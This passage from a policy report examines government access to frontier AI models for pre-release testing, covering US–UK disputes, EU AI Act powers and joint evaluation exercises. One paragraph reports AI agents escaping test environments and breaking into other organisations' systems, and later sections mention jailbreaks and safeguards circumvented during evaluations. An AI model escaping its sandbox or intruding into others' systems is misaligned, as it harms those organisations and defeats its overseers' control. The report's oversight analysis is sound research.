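Lutnick's list covered one model under export controls. In July CNBC reported a much broader practice, citing two people familiar with the matter. Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak gave selected organisations early use of powerful cyber models. CNBC's sources said the government would have to approve the partners in both programmes from then on. TNW's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* linked the change to Gold Eagle, a new government clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. A White House official disputed that approval was required, describing the companies' participation as voluntary and saying the government doesn't "provide approvals for AI releases".

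This denial doesn't fully rebut the report, because officials could approve a list of partners without approving a release. Anthropic also said in both June and September that it was coordinating with the government to extend access to more partners, including foreign ones, which suggests some government role. But coordination could mean anything from notifying officials to giving them a veto, and the statements don't make clear which.

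These partners receive the models for defence, not for testing. The July report matters for testing mainly because it suggests that American officials had begun to decide which foreigners could access each model.

### Mythos 5.1 and the September request

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. About a week later the Financial Times reported that UK AISI had not received the model for testing before the launch, though similar American organisations had. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, reports that this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release evaluations. British testers could still use the public version, Fable 5.1, once it was out, but its safeguards block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity, where testers most need to see what a model can do.

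A shortage of time doesn't explain the decision very well. METR (2026), an American non-profit, had access to Mythos 5.1 for ten business days before the launch and could read the model's reasoning. Anthropic also gave it scores on 212 benchmarks and an interview with a staff member. But METR's work was no substitute for the British tests, because it assessed the model's ability to do AI research, not to carry out cyberattacks, and Anthropic had the opportunity to review and edit METR's summary.

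Anthropic gave no public reason. One possible explanation is that UK AISI had paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the July incident and did not resume most of its work until about 1 October. However, no public evidence connects the pause to Anthropic's decision, and OpenAI let the institute test GPT-6 Astra during the pause, before the model's release in early September. The British government cited that test in its response and said that the institute continued to work closely with companies "including Anthropic", according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Ruberry (2026) described British fears that Washington alone would end up reviewing frontier models in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*.

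On 24 September Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until US agencies had tested them. Politico cited an unnamed senior administration official, who said the aim was to secure American systems before the companies shared the models with partners. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg.

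The official also said that this had been American policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". That may be true even though UK AISI helped to test Fable 5 and tested GPT-6 Astra before their releases, because American agencies could have gone first both times. If they did, the policy left Britain enough time to test before each launch, and something changed with Mythos 5.1. It is unclear whether the request caused Anthropic to withhold that model. Politico wrote only that the company appeared to have agreed so far, and the published accounts don't say when the White House made the request.

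### The reversal and British access since October

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had changed its mind and would again let developers give Britain early access. Reuters reported, in a story carried by The Straits Times, that representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic had not immediately responded.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days of lost access, but that is the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports, not how long UK AISI went without a model. By 11 October, Mythos 5.1 had been out for 40 days, and the Telegraph reported that developers could share models, not that Anthropic had shared this one.

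TNW suggested in September that the next launch would show whether Mythos 5.1 was an exception. That launch came on 9 November, with Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). British testers had access before the launch. AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on 2 December, reports results from the institute's pre-deployment testing, including tests on a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2. The two governments' testers also seem to be on good terms. AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published the day after the Telegraph report, lists CAISI, by its new name, among the institute's partners.

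Britain has therefore regained access to models before release, at least from Anthropic. It is harder to say whether that access is as good as it was in the spring, because an institute can truthfully report pre-deployment results whether it gets a model three days or three weeks before launch.

### Should American systems come first?

The American case for controlling access starts with the danger that a model good at finding software flaws poses to any country that hasn't repaired its own systems. If American agencies see the model first and fix the flaws it finds, a later leak does less damage in the United States. Each additional tester makes a leak more likely, and the July incident showed that even a well-staffed institute can lose control of a test. The CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, has also compared the most advanced models to nuclear weapons, which governments don't normally give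 to allies to inspect.

Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, described a more political motive. He argued that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, so a British-led network of institutes that depends on early access to American models could look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. He called any British AI strategy that relied on UK AISI for more than two years "unserious".

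Security is a good reason for the United States to start first, but a weaker reason to make Britain wait until the American review is finished, because British tests don't slow down American repairs. Suppose the American review takes 30 days and the British tests take ten. If they overlap, both can be done by day 30. If Britain has to wait, its tests finish on day 40, and the developer must either postpone its launch or drop them. A developer with competitors close behind will be tempted to drop them. The risk of a leak is a reason not to overlap the tests, but developers could reduce it by keeping the model on their own computers and requiring live monitoring, which UK AISI has now introduced.

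If the developer drops the British tests, users in both the United States and Britain get a model with flaws that only a second, independent tester would have found. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the Mythos 5.1 decision a "worrying precedent" and noted that UK AISI has more capacity overall than CAISI. Chatham House had argued in July that restricting foreign institutes doesn't make the United States readier for a global crisis involving AI, such as a financial crash, and weakens the evidence governments would need to handle one.

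The public evidence favors the opposing case. That case would be weaker if the American agencies had found something that made Mythos 5.1 especially dangerous to share, but the official who defended the request described a general policy rather than a particular finding.

### What the episode shows about voluntary agreements

A voluntary agreement gives a foreign tester very little protection from the developer's home government. The United States used a legal order to cut off foreigners in June, but by September a request was reportedly enough. Anthropic had good reason to comply with such a request, because it had promised to cooperate on protocols for future models and Lutnick had kept the power to reimpose controls. Britain's access depended on non-binding memoranda and the companies' goodwill.

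Some critics concluded that Britain should stop relying on goodwill. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, wrote that an institute in this position "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing mandatory. A British law might have helped in September, when a developer could have cited it as a reason to turn down the White House. It would not have helped in June, because Anthropic could not have obeyed a British order to supply Mythos 5 without breaking an American one. Its easiest option would have been to leave the British market.

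The reversal is evidence that voluntary access can still have value after the home government objects. Within about a month of the Telegraph report, Britain had tested another of Anthropic's models before release. Because the arrangement was informal, access was easy to withdraw but also easy to restore, with no treaty to renegotiate. The White House has not explained why it changed course, but presumably it also saw some benefit in British testing or in good relations with Britain. American agencies may simply have finished with Mythos 5.1, but the Telegraph described a change of policy, which would be better for Britain because it would also cover later models.

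Even so, restoring access was as much Washington's decision as withdrawing it had been. University of Surrey researchers have recommended that governments negotiate guarantees of access with one another instead of relying on commercial contracts. Such a guarantee would bind the government that has the power to interfere. The United States might promise, for example, that British testers could start no later than the fifteenth day of an American review. It would almost certainly keep an exception for national security, so the promise might not hold if events like June's happened again. But Britain could cite the promise when American officials wanted only to test first.

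Britain would have to offer something in return, and its bargaining power would depend partly on whether it negotiated alone. A guarantee for Britain would not cover Japan or Australia, and the United States could ask each of them for separate concessions. If the three negotiated together, the United States would find it harder to play them off against one another. According to Chatham House, the Trump administration prefers bilateral partnerships, which would let it bargain with each ally separately.

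## Governments and developers without agreements

Britain had access that the White House could take away, but most governments have never had any. A government may be denied access, may lack the staff and secure computers to use a model, or may never have asked. An equal-treatment clause would help a government that is being denied access, but a government with no testers needs money and training first. The European Union (EU) is the best-documented case, and it had trouble with both access and capacity.

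### How ENISA got Mythos 5

Agencies in the EU had less access than UK AISI from the start. In April 2026, while UK AISI was testing Mythos Preview, Germany's cybersecurity agency could only talk to Anthropic about how the model worked, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. In May, 30 members of the European Parliament called for the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, to get access. A parliamentary committee invited Anthropic to a public hearing, but the company declined, citing short notice, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*.

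Officials from the European Commission, the EU's executive, met Anthropic in San Francisco on 29 May, and the company then offered ENISA access. Before the agency could start, the EU had to set up a mechanism with suitable security safeguards, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*. The two sides also had to agree how much access Anthropic would have to EU systems when European bodies used the model, according to a Financial Times report cited in heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos*.

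On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access for all foreigners. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) counted ENISA among the organisations that lost access. But an ENISA official had told reporters in early June that the agency did not yet have access, so the order probably suspended an offer that ENISA had never used. Two American companies that had started earlier, Dragos and Cisco, kept access to Mythos Preview throughout, according to Constantin's *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (2026).

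The Commission responded that such measures must not discriminate against partners, and it held talks with the White House. But the order doesn't seem to have been aimed at Europe. IAPP's *The Anthropic episode* argues that officials wanted to stop a model they thought unsafe, and that export control, which works by restricting foreigners, was the only legal tool immediately available. Americans lost access to the models too, which supports this reading.

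The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, but the Commission did not confirm that ENISA was testing Mythos 5 until 10 September, 104 days after the San Francisco meeting. The controls had been in force for only 18 of those days. Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI* (2026), a Dutch news agency report, describes months of hard bargaining over how far ENISA could use the model. American control may still explain part of the delay after June, because Anthropic was coordinating with the US government over which foreign partners could have Mythos 5.

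ENISA was therefore testing Mythos 5 after release. The model had gone to selected partners three months earlier, and its more restricted counterpart, Fable 5, was already on sale to the public. ENISA also had no access to Mythos 5.1, which had been out for nine days. OpenAI moved faster but also gave the agency access only after release, within about a week of GPT-6 Astra's launch on 3 September.

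Anthropic limits ENISA to defensive use of Mythos 5, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. ENISA is therefore more like a trusted partner, such as a bank repairing its own software, than like UK AISI. It can help Europeans protect their systems, but it got access too late to get a flaw fixed before launch.

### Access by law

The EU has another way to examine models that doesn't depend on developers' voluntary cooperation. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, against developers of general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of tasks. This power covers any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever the company is based, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

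The Commission's AI Office starts with informal talks, which the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls its "first tool of choice". Developers must also tell the Commission once they realise that a model they are building will be among the most advanced. If talks don't settle a question, the office can demand documents. The law's text, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 92*, then allows the office to evaluate the model itself if the documents are insufficient, or to investigate a risk serious enough to affect the EU as a whole. It must first consult a board of member state representatives. Finally, it can require the developer to reduce the risk or withdraw the model.

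The European Commission can demand deeper access than any of the published voluntary agreements provide. Its detailed rules, in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), list the model's parameters, its source code and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off the logs that would record what the Commission's testers do. This stops the developer from learning the test questions and training its next model on them. But the developer also can't notice a test going wrong, as UK AISI's did in July, so the Commission would need its own live monitoring.

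A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, according to *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, a commentary by the law firm CMS. In urgent cases, the European Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if the evidence appears to show a breach of the law.

The Act still does not create a routine government test before release. Most leading developers have signed a voluntary code of practice that explains how to comply with it. The code requires them to finish assessing a model's risks two weeks before putting it on the EU market, but they do the assessment themselves. CMS also asked whether the EU had any authority over Mythos before Anthropic offered it in Europe. The law therefore gives the Commission more power over a model that is on sale in Europe, or about to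 be, than over one still inside the company.

This weakness is central to the Commission's first case. In the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic escaped test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. Both companies voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information in October, according to Euronews, as cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Some lawyers doubt that the Act applies, because it exempts research and the agents escaped during tests.

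By 6 December the Commission was considering formal investigations, which could open that month or in January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" so far, so in this case, at least, it had not yet used its power to test a model.

Even the requests could be valuable, because they cover external evaluation. The Commission might learn from the replies what American and British testers found, apart from anything classified. Governments outside the EU may not benefit, because the Commission's rules restrict disclosure of business secrets and other confidential information. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, hopes that the Act will produce information that other countries' regulators can build on. If the Commission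 keeps most of it confidential, the Act will give the EU better evidence but do little for a global regime.

### Why a small country can't copy the AI Act

A developer will comply with a demanding law if leaving the market would cost it more. Suppose compliance costs a developer €50 million a year, and it makes an annual profit of €4 per inhabitant before that expense. It would stay in the EU, where it earns €1.8 billion from about 450 million people, but leave a country of 5 million, where it earns €20 million. On these assumptions, a country needs more than 12.5 million people for the developer to comply rather than leave.

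Higher fines wouldn't help the small country. If it copied the EU's fine of 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, a company that earns €20 million there would have even more reason to leave. If the company left, the country's hospitals and businesses would lose the model, which is a lot for a government to give up for a test it may not have the staff to run.

The EU's market power has limits too. The Act can't make an American company disobey an American order. Britain, which has no such law, ran into the same problem. The United States can also retaliate. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, President Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price" (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). A small country that depends on trade with the United States would find such a threat much harder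 to ignore.

It is also unclear how much the law helped ENISA get Mythos 5. The agency got it less than six weeks after the Commission gained its powers, and the Commission had said it would seek access to models if necessary. But Anthropic made its offer in May, before the Commission had those powers, and the Commission has not said whether pressure made a difference.

Small countries can share in this kind of power by joining a larger group. Malta has about half a million people, and no leading developer would change its plans for a Maltese law. As an EU member, Malta has a seat on the board that the AI Office consults, and it benefits from the EU's threat to exclude developers from the whole European market.

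### What access requires

The full cost of testing is higher than CAISI's $10 million a year, because the centre can also use classified expertise from the NSA and other agencies. A country without such agencies would need more money and staff to do the same work.

Even the EU is short of people. The AI Office had 145 staff in July 2026, of whom 38 worked on AI safety, according to Soares. The Commission has proposed 38 more staff for enforcement, subject to the 2027 budget. Christoph cites a recommendation that the office have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The office can also draw on a panel of 60 independent experts, which the Commission appointed in June, but they are advisers with two-year terms rather than a standing team of testers.

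Secure facilities take time to build, as the ENISA talks showed. In *Commission presents EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the European Commission promised a secure platform for testing AI in cybersecurity and a separate EU evaluation capacity, which it expects to be operating in 2027. The EU will therefore have legal power to examine models months before it has all the means to do so.

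A developer also needs a reason to choose a particular government. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that Anthropic would give about 150 more organisations early use of Mythos Preview for cyber defence. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. The company estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This is a sensible way to ration a dangerous tool, but a water company in a country of 10 million could hardly compete unless other countries also relied on its software.

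The new organisations were in more than 15 countries, and the Financial Times named 15 of those countries in a report relayed by Capital Brief's *Anthropic expands Mythos to 200 organisations*. All the named countries except India were rich, and none was in Africa or Latin America. This pattern follows from the selection criterion, because poorer countries ranked low on how many people an attack would affect. Anthropic said that it intended to expand its geographical reach much further, so it doesn't seem to have decided to keep them out.

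Lack of interest is the hardest explanation to establish. A government that has never asked for a model may not care about testing, or it may have been deterred by the cost of a secure laboratory and the odds of refusal. Kenya's membership of the International Network suggests some interest in how testing works, but it doesn't show whether Kenya would want to test models itself. One way to find out would be to offer several governments access, with the money and training to use it, and see which accepted.

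### Doing without an agreement

A government with no agreement can still get some evidence about advanced models.

| Substitute | Permission needed | When the evidence arrives | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other governments' published findings | None | Usually after release | The testers decide what to publish |
| A regional institute shared by several countries | The developer's and its home government's, unless a law requires access | Possibly before release | Members must agree on costs and on who sees the results |
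| Private evaluators | The developer's, for access before release | Sometimes before release | Evaluators may depend on developers for access |
| Tests of open-weight models | None | After the parameters are published | They don't test the safeguards of closed models |

Governments without agreements can use published findings for free. Officials in Nairobi can read UK AISI's published results on GPT-6 Astra as easily as officials in London can. But they can't choose what gets tested, and publication can stop without warning, as CAISI's did in 2026. A small institute could add most by testing what the large ones are likely to miss, such as how a model responds to dangerous requests in Swahili. It could run these tests on the public version of the model, without special access.

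Ten countries could share the cost of one institute, matching CAISI's budget by paying $1 million a year each. They would also have only one site to secure. On the earlier assumption that each institute has a 1 per cent annual risk of a leak, the total risk would be 1 per cent a year, compared with 9.6 per cent for ten separate institutes. The difficulty is political, because every member would have to trust the others with findings about weapons and cyberattacks. The EU's planned evaluation capacity is the closest example, but it will depend on institutions that member states have spent decades building.

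Private evaluators sometimes get access to models when governments can't. METR, for instance, had Mythos 5.1 before its launch when UK AISI reportedly did not. A small country could pay such a group to answer its own questions, but the developer would still control access before release. The country would also have to check the group's independence, and the Commission's rules are a useful guide. Before appointing an expert, the Commission must consider any ownership, management or staff the expert shares with developers, and any contracts with them over at least the previous 12 months. Strict rules of this kind could exclude some of the best candidates, since evaluators often learn about frontier models by working with their developers. Christoph describes the pool of qualified independent evaluators as very thin.

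Open-weight models give governments the most freedom to test. A government with enough computing power can download one, remove its safeguards and test it for as long as it likes. If CAISI's eight-month estimate for DeepSeek V4 is typical, these tests show roughly what the leading closed models could do eight months earlier, which is late for a warning about the frontier. But criminals can also download open models and remove the safeguards, so for many governments these models may be a more immediate threat than the leading closed ones. Open models can also help with defence, and the Commission's action plan advises organisations to start using the AI tools already available, including open-source models, to find and fix flaws.

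A country with little money would probably do best to read what the large institutes publish, test open models, and pay for a few tests that nobody else is doing. None of this replaces testing before release, because if a closed model has a dangerous ability that its developer and the insiders have missed or kept quiet about, outsiders will learn of it only once people are using the model.

### What a developer gains by signing

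A testing agreement gives a developer expert feedback and a record of government testing to show customers. OpenAI published an account of its work with CAISI and UK AISI, and Anthropic cited its work with both when it signed an agreement with Japan. Smaller companies that no government has tested lack such a record. Having one probably matters to a bank choosing a supplier, but there is no public measure of how much.

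The evidence that agreements help companies win government contracts is even weaker. Australia's memorandum rules out preferential treatment for Anthropic in public purchasing. Anthropic also faced the June order despite its American agreement, so signing earned it little official favour, if any.

The EU's code of practice offers a clearer reward for signing. According to Christoph, the Commission promises in its guidelines to place more trust in signatories, while other developers can expect more requests for information and will have to answer in more detail. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral AI signed, but Meta did not. The difference might matter more to a small company than to Meta, because a small company has fewer lawyers to answer the extra requests.

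### Reviewing closed models only

The White House's unpublished review framework covers only closed models, which puts most of the burden on OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026) names Meta, Nvidia, Mistral and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot among the developers of open models. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, complained that a voluntary framework limited to closed models "concentrates the uncertainty" on a few companies.

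The burden is real but easy to exaggerate. If the leading American models are eight months ahead of DeepSeek's, a 30-day delay would use up about an eighth of that lead. But 30 days is the maximum, and a developer can run its own tests and prepare for launch during the review. Uncertainty may do more damage than the delay itself, because a company can plan around a fixed review more easily than around a request that arrives a few days before launch.

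TechCentral.ie suggests that the exemption was meant to keep the United States competitive with China. There is also a practical case for it, since the strongest open models still trail the best closed ones and any government can test open models once they are released. Reviewing the closed models therefore means examining the most dangerous abilities first.

However, this argument gets weaker as open models improve. Suppose a closed model crosses the government's threshold today and an open one reaches the same level eight months later. The open model escapes review even though nobody can recall it, whereas the closed model's developer can still withdraw it or strengthen its safeguards. The exemption might also encourage some developers to publish their parameters, as might the government's much weaker power to cut off customers who already have a copy. Most companies that earn their money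 by selling access would have strong reasons not to publish, but the framework gives an undecided company an incentive to make a release it can't reverse.

Open developers can't avoid the AI Act in the same way. Christoph describes Meta as facing heavier scrutiny because it stayed outside the code, which could happen only if the law already applied to it. A developer that the US government doesn't review can therefore still face more scrutiny from the EU than its rivals do.

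### Mistral, Cohere and the Chinese developers

None of the five developers with published CAISI agreements is European, Canadian or Chinese, except arguably Google DeepMind, which is based in London but has an American parent company. The absence of other developers from these places does not necessarily mean that CAISI turned them away.

Mistral signed the European code, so it is clearly willing to accept some oversight. But its open models fall outside the White House review, and American testers can download them without an agreement. Mistral may even have gained from being outside the American system, because the US government's control over its own developers gave foreign competitors a selling point. After the June cut-off, French leaders called on their government to speed up its support for Mistral. *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026)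 described a wider push for "sovereign AI", meaning systems that a foreign government can't switch off.

Much less is known about Cohere, a Canadian developer that sells mainly to businesses. No public record shows that it asked CAISI for an agreement or that CAISI refused one. With five developers to serve on a small budget, CAISI has good reason to start with the companies whose models are most capable, which alone could explain why Cohere has no agreement. Customers might still see this as a bad sign, which would be unfair if Cohere had simply never been a priority.

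It is hard to tell whether Chinese developers lack agreements because of exclusion, limited capacity or lack of interest. CAISI tests their models partly to gauge foreign competition, and it is unlikely to offer a Chinese company an agreement involving classified testing. But there is no public sign that DeepSeek or Moonshot wants one, and the Chinese government might object if they did. CAISI can test their open models without an agreement anyway.

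CAISI criticizes the Chinese companies publicly without the private warning that a partner receives. OpenAI could fix the ChatGPT Agent flaws and announce the repair itself, whereas CAISI published DeepSeek's weaknesses in a report. This could put customers off Chinese models even if unpublished tests of American models had found equally serious problems. Readers can't compare the two fairly while CAISI publishes so little about the companies that have signed agreements.

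Open release has at least let every government test Chinese models. If DeepSeek or Moonshot kept its best model closed, American and British institutes would for the first time need the company's consent to test it. The AI Act could compel access only if the company offered that model in Europe.

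## Shared test methods and recognition of each other's results

If testing institutes used the same methods or relied on one another's results, governments would need fewer testing agreements, and those without any would lose less. Trade negotiators have tried both approaches because having many separate deals causes problems even for the countries that signed them.

### The spaghetti bowl

In the 1990s Bhagwati called this problem the "spaghetti bowl", after the tangle of lines on a map of overlapping trade deals. Each deal has its own tariffs, timetable and rules of origin, which determine whether a product counts as made in a member country. Suppose a Mexican factory makes a $500 bicycle, with $250 of its value coming from Mexican parts and labour. The bicycle enters duty-free under a deal that requires 40 per cent local content, but is charged the full tariff under one that requires 60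 per cent. The factory must keep separate records for each market, and may have to buy more expensive local parts or give up the lower tariff.

Testing agreements could become tangled in the same way. Six developers and ten governments would need up to 60 bilateral agreements, each with its own definition of a "major" model and its own security rules. One common text would need only 16 accessions, one for each developer and government. Adding an eleventh government would require up to six more bilateral agreements, or one more accession to the common text.

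But a common text would not by itself reduce the amount of testing. If each government still ran its own tests, six new models would mean 60 rounds of testing under either system.

### Three ways to avoid repeating a test

Suppose two countries limit how hot the handle of an electric kettle may get, one to 50°C and the other to 60°C. They could harmonise by adopting the same test and the same limit, though each might still test every kettle itself. The stricter country could instead accept measurements from its partner's laboratories and apply its own limit to them. A handle measured at 55°C would then fail without being measured again. Or the stricter country could accept its partner's decision to pass the kettle and admit it.

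Accepting a partner's laboratory doesn't require identical rules. The *Briefing Paper on Mutual Recognition Agreements* (2001) from TACD, a forum of European and American consumer groups, explains that mutual recognition can be based on the importing country's own standards. The table applies the three remedies to six new AI models and ten governments.

| Remedy | What a government takes from its partner | What it still does itself | Rounds of testing |
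|---|---|---|---|
| The same test everywhere | The method | Runs the test and judges the result | 60 |
| Acceptance of a partner's laboratory | The measurements | Judges them by its own limits | As few as 6 |
| Acceptance of a partner's verdict | The decision | Nothing more | As few as 6 |

Cutting the number all the way to six would miss flaws that only a second, independent tester finds, so the sensible aim is to stop institutes repeating identical tests. Accepting another institute's verdict is also barely possible in AI at the moment. UK AISI, for example, refuses to certify models as safe, so it issues no safety verdict that others could accept.

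### The 1998 agreement between the EU and the United States

The *Agreement on Mutual Recognition* (European Community and United States, 1998) covers six sectors: telecommunications equipment, electromagnetic compatibility (whether a device's electrical noise disturbs other devices), electrical safety, recreational boats, the manufacture of medicines, and medical devices. Each side accepts test results from the other's laboratories as evidence that a product meets the importing side's requirements. An American laboratory could test a radio against European rules, and the manufacturer would not need a second test in Europe.

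This worked for telecommunications equipment and electromagnetic compatibility. The electrical safety part failed, largely because the American workplace safety regulator insisted on approving laboratories itself. The medical devices part also made little progress. The US Food and Drug Administration's draft *Implementation Plan for the Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2000) still described a "confidence building programme" two years after the deal.

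For medicines, the wording gave regulators wide scope to refuse. The FDA (1998) explained in its rule that the importing authority "may normally endorse" a factory inspection report, and only if it had already judged the other side's regulatory system equivalent to its own. That judgement took so long that the FDA did not finish recognising the inspectorates of all the EU countries until 2019, two years after the two sides rewrote the medicines part.

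Recognition seems to have been easiest where an instrument produces a number and a mistake is unlikely to kill anyone. Inspecting a medicine factory and testing an AI model for dangerous abilities both depend more on judgement. AI testers also have much less time to build confidence in each other's work. If AI performance in some areas doubles every eight months, as UK AISI has estimated, it would double four times during a confidence-building programme of just under three years. The tests the programme had approved might be useless by the end.

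### How shared standards help or harm outsiders

A deal on standards can also affect countries outside it. Chen and Mattoo (2008), in *Regionalism in Standards*, examined this with industry-level data. The working-paper version (2004) covers 42 countries from 1986 to 2001. It sets out the reasoning in a model where a firm pays a fixed cost to adapt its product to each different standard, plus a cost per unit that rises with the standard's strictness and varies by country.

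Suppose two countries have different standards, and exporters sell 1,000 units in each. Adapting to a standard costs €1,000. A firm in a member country pays €1 a unit to meet the lax standard and €1.50 to meet the strict one, while a firm in a poor non-member country pays €3 and €4.50. The table shows each firm's total compliance cost.

| | Firm in a member country | Firm in a poor outside country |
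|---|---|---|
| Separate standards | €4,500 | €9,500 |
| One strict standard | €4,000 | €10,000 |
| Mutual recognition, open to outsiders | €3,000 | €7,000 |
| Mutual recognition, members only | €3,000 | €9,500 |

Harmonising at the strict level saves the member's firm €500 because it adapts its product only once, but the outsider's higher cost per unit outweighs that saving. Mutual recognition lets firms meet whichever standard is cheaper and sell in both countries. If it covers outsiders, the poor country's firm saves the most. If it excludes them, that firm's costs stay the same while its competitors' costs fall by a third.

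The trade data broadly fit this pattern. Harmonisation increased trade within a region and exports from rich countries outside it, but exports from poor countries outside it fell. Mutual recognition increased trade with everyone unless it came with restrictive rules of origin. The EU's agreement with the United States accepted third-country products that had passed a test in either place, but its agreements with Australia and New Zealand did not.

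The losses to outsiders can be large. In 2013, Mattoo cited research on the EU's common limit for aflatoxin, a poison produced by mould. The limit required eight member states to tighten their rules drastically, and it may have reduced African exports of cereals, dried fruit and nuts to Europe by as much as $670 million.

AI testing agreements would involve similar choices. If Britain and the United States recognised each other's tests only for models made in their own countries, a Korean developer's model would have to be tested twice, while Anthropic's would be tested once. A common method that only a rich institute could afford to run would shut out smaller institutes, much as the strict aflatoxin limit shut out African farmers. Free, public methods would include them, since a government could use the methods without joining an agreement.

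### The joint tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

The closest cooperation so far on unreleased models took place in late 2024, when US AISI (CAISI's predecessor) and UK AISI examined an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They gave Anthropic their findings before the model's release on 22 October and published a summary in November. Their *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* describes "separate but complementary tests" covering biology, cyberattacks, software development and safeguards.

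The cyber results show why such findings are hard to combine. The American institute used 40 public challenges, and the new model solved 32.5 per cent of them, slightly fewer than the 35 per cent solved by the best of three comparison models. The British institute used 47 challenges, 32 of them private, and found that the new model did better than the best comparison model at "apprentice" level, solving 36 per cent of those challenges against 29 per cent. The American gap was a single challenge, 13 solved instead of 14, and the institutes warned that small differences might be within the margin of error.

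The two institutes agreed more clearly on safeguards, which both routinely got around. In biology, they published only the American findings because UK AISI withheld its own. Britain had still done its own testing, so neither government was relying on the other's work.

In December, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) reported on their pre-release tests of a version of OpenAI's o1, this time covering biology, cyberattacks and software development. UK AISI again had its own methods and results, which the report presents in separate sections. In both cases, joint testing meant that two institutes examined the same model, compared findings and published together. This probably saved the developers some trouble, but neither institute gave up its own tests.

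### The International Network's exercises

The International Network has published three joint exercises, whose main purpose was to compare methods.

| | Autumn 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama-3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | One closed and one open-weight model for fraud and data leaks, two open-source models for hacking |
| Tasks | School mathematics, reading and general knowledge | Requests about crime, privacy and copyright, and jailbreaks | Fraud, leaks of sensitive information and hacking |
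| Languages | 14 in one of the tests | 10 | 9 for fraud and leaks |
| Who ran the models | US, UK and Singapore | Singapore, with separate runs by Japan and Australia | Singapore, France and South Korea for fraud and leaks, and the UK, EU and Australia for hacking |

In the first exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes gave the same model the same school mathematics questions. The model scored 89.9 per cent in Singapore's test and 96.4 per cent in the American one. The institutes shared their code and logs and traced the difference to technical settings, such as the limit on how much text the model could write and how the software extracted its final answer. After corrections, Singapore's score rose to 96.2 per cent, and all three scores were within 1.6 percentage points of one another.

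Debugging didn't eliminate the testers' disagreement over reading comprehension. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports that the model scored 73.3 in the British test, 77.5 in Singapore's and 82.7 in the American one. The American testers had spent more time improving their instructions and had told the model to reason step by step. All three scores are correct, but the British one shows roughly what a user gets from a simple question, while the American one is closer to the best the model can do.

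The second exercise tested whether safeguards hold in different languages. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts and used a third AI model to score the answers, which human reviewers then checked. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that the automatic scorer and the reviewers disagreed on more than 5 per cent of answers in six of the ten languages, and on 18.9 per cent in Japanese. Often the tested model gave a warning followed by harmful advice, and the scorer passed the answer because of the warning.

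The third exercise examined agents. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the part on fraud and leaks, two automatic scorers disagreed with human reviewers in 15 to 41 per cent of cases, depending on the scorer and the language. The reviewers also disagreed among themselves, for example about whether an agent may send someone's personal data to a doctor without removing the name.

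The hacking tests were more encouraging for anyone who wants comparable results. Changing the agent's instructions or removing one of its tools had no significant effect on its success rate, though a setting that makes answers more random lowered one of the two models' success rate. But chance affected the results a great deal. Each model attempted every task ten times, and in one set of 79 tasks, one model solved 45 of them in some attempts but not in others. Two institutes that ran each task only once could easily have reported different results for the same model.

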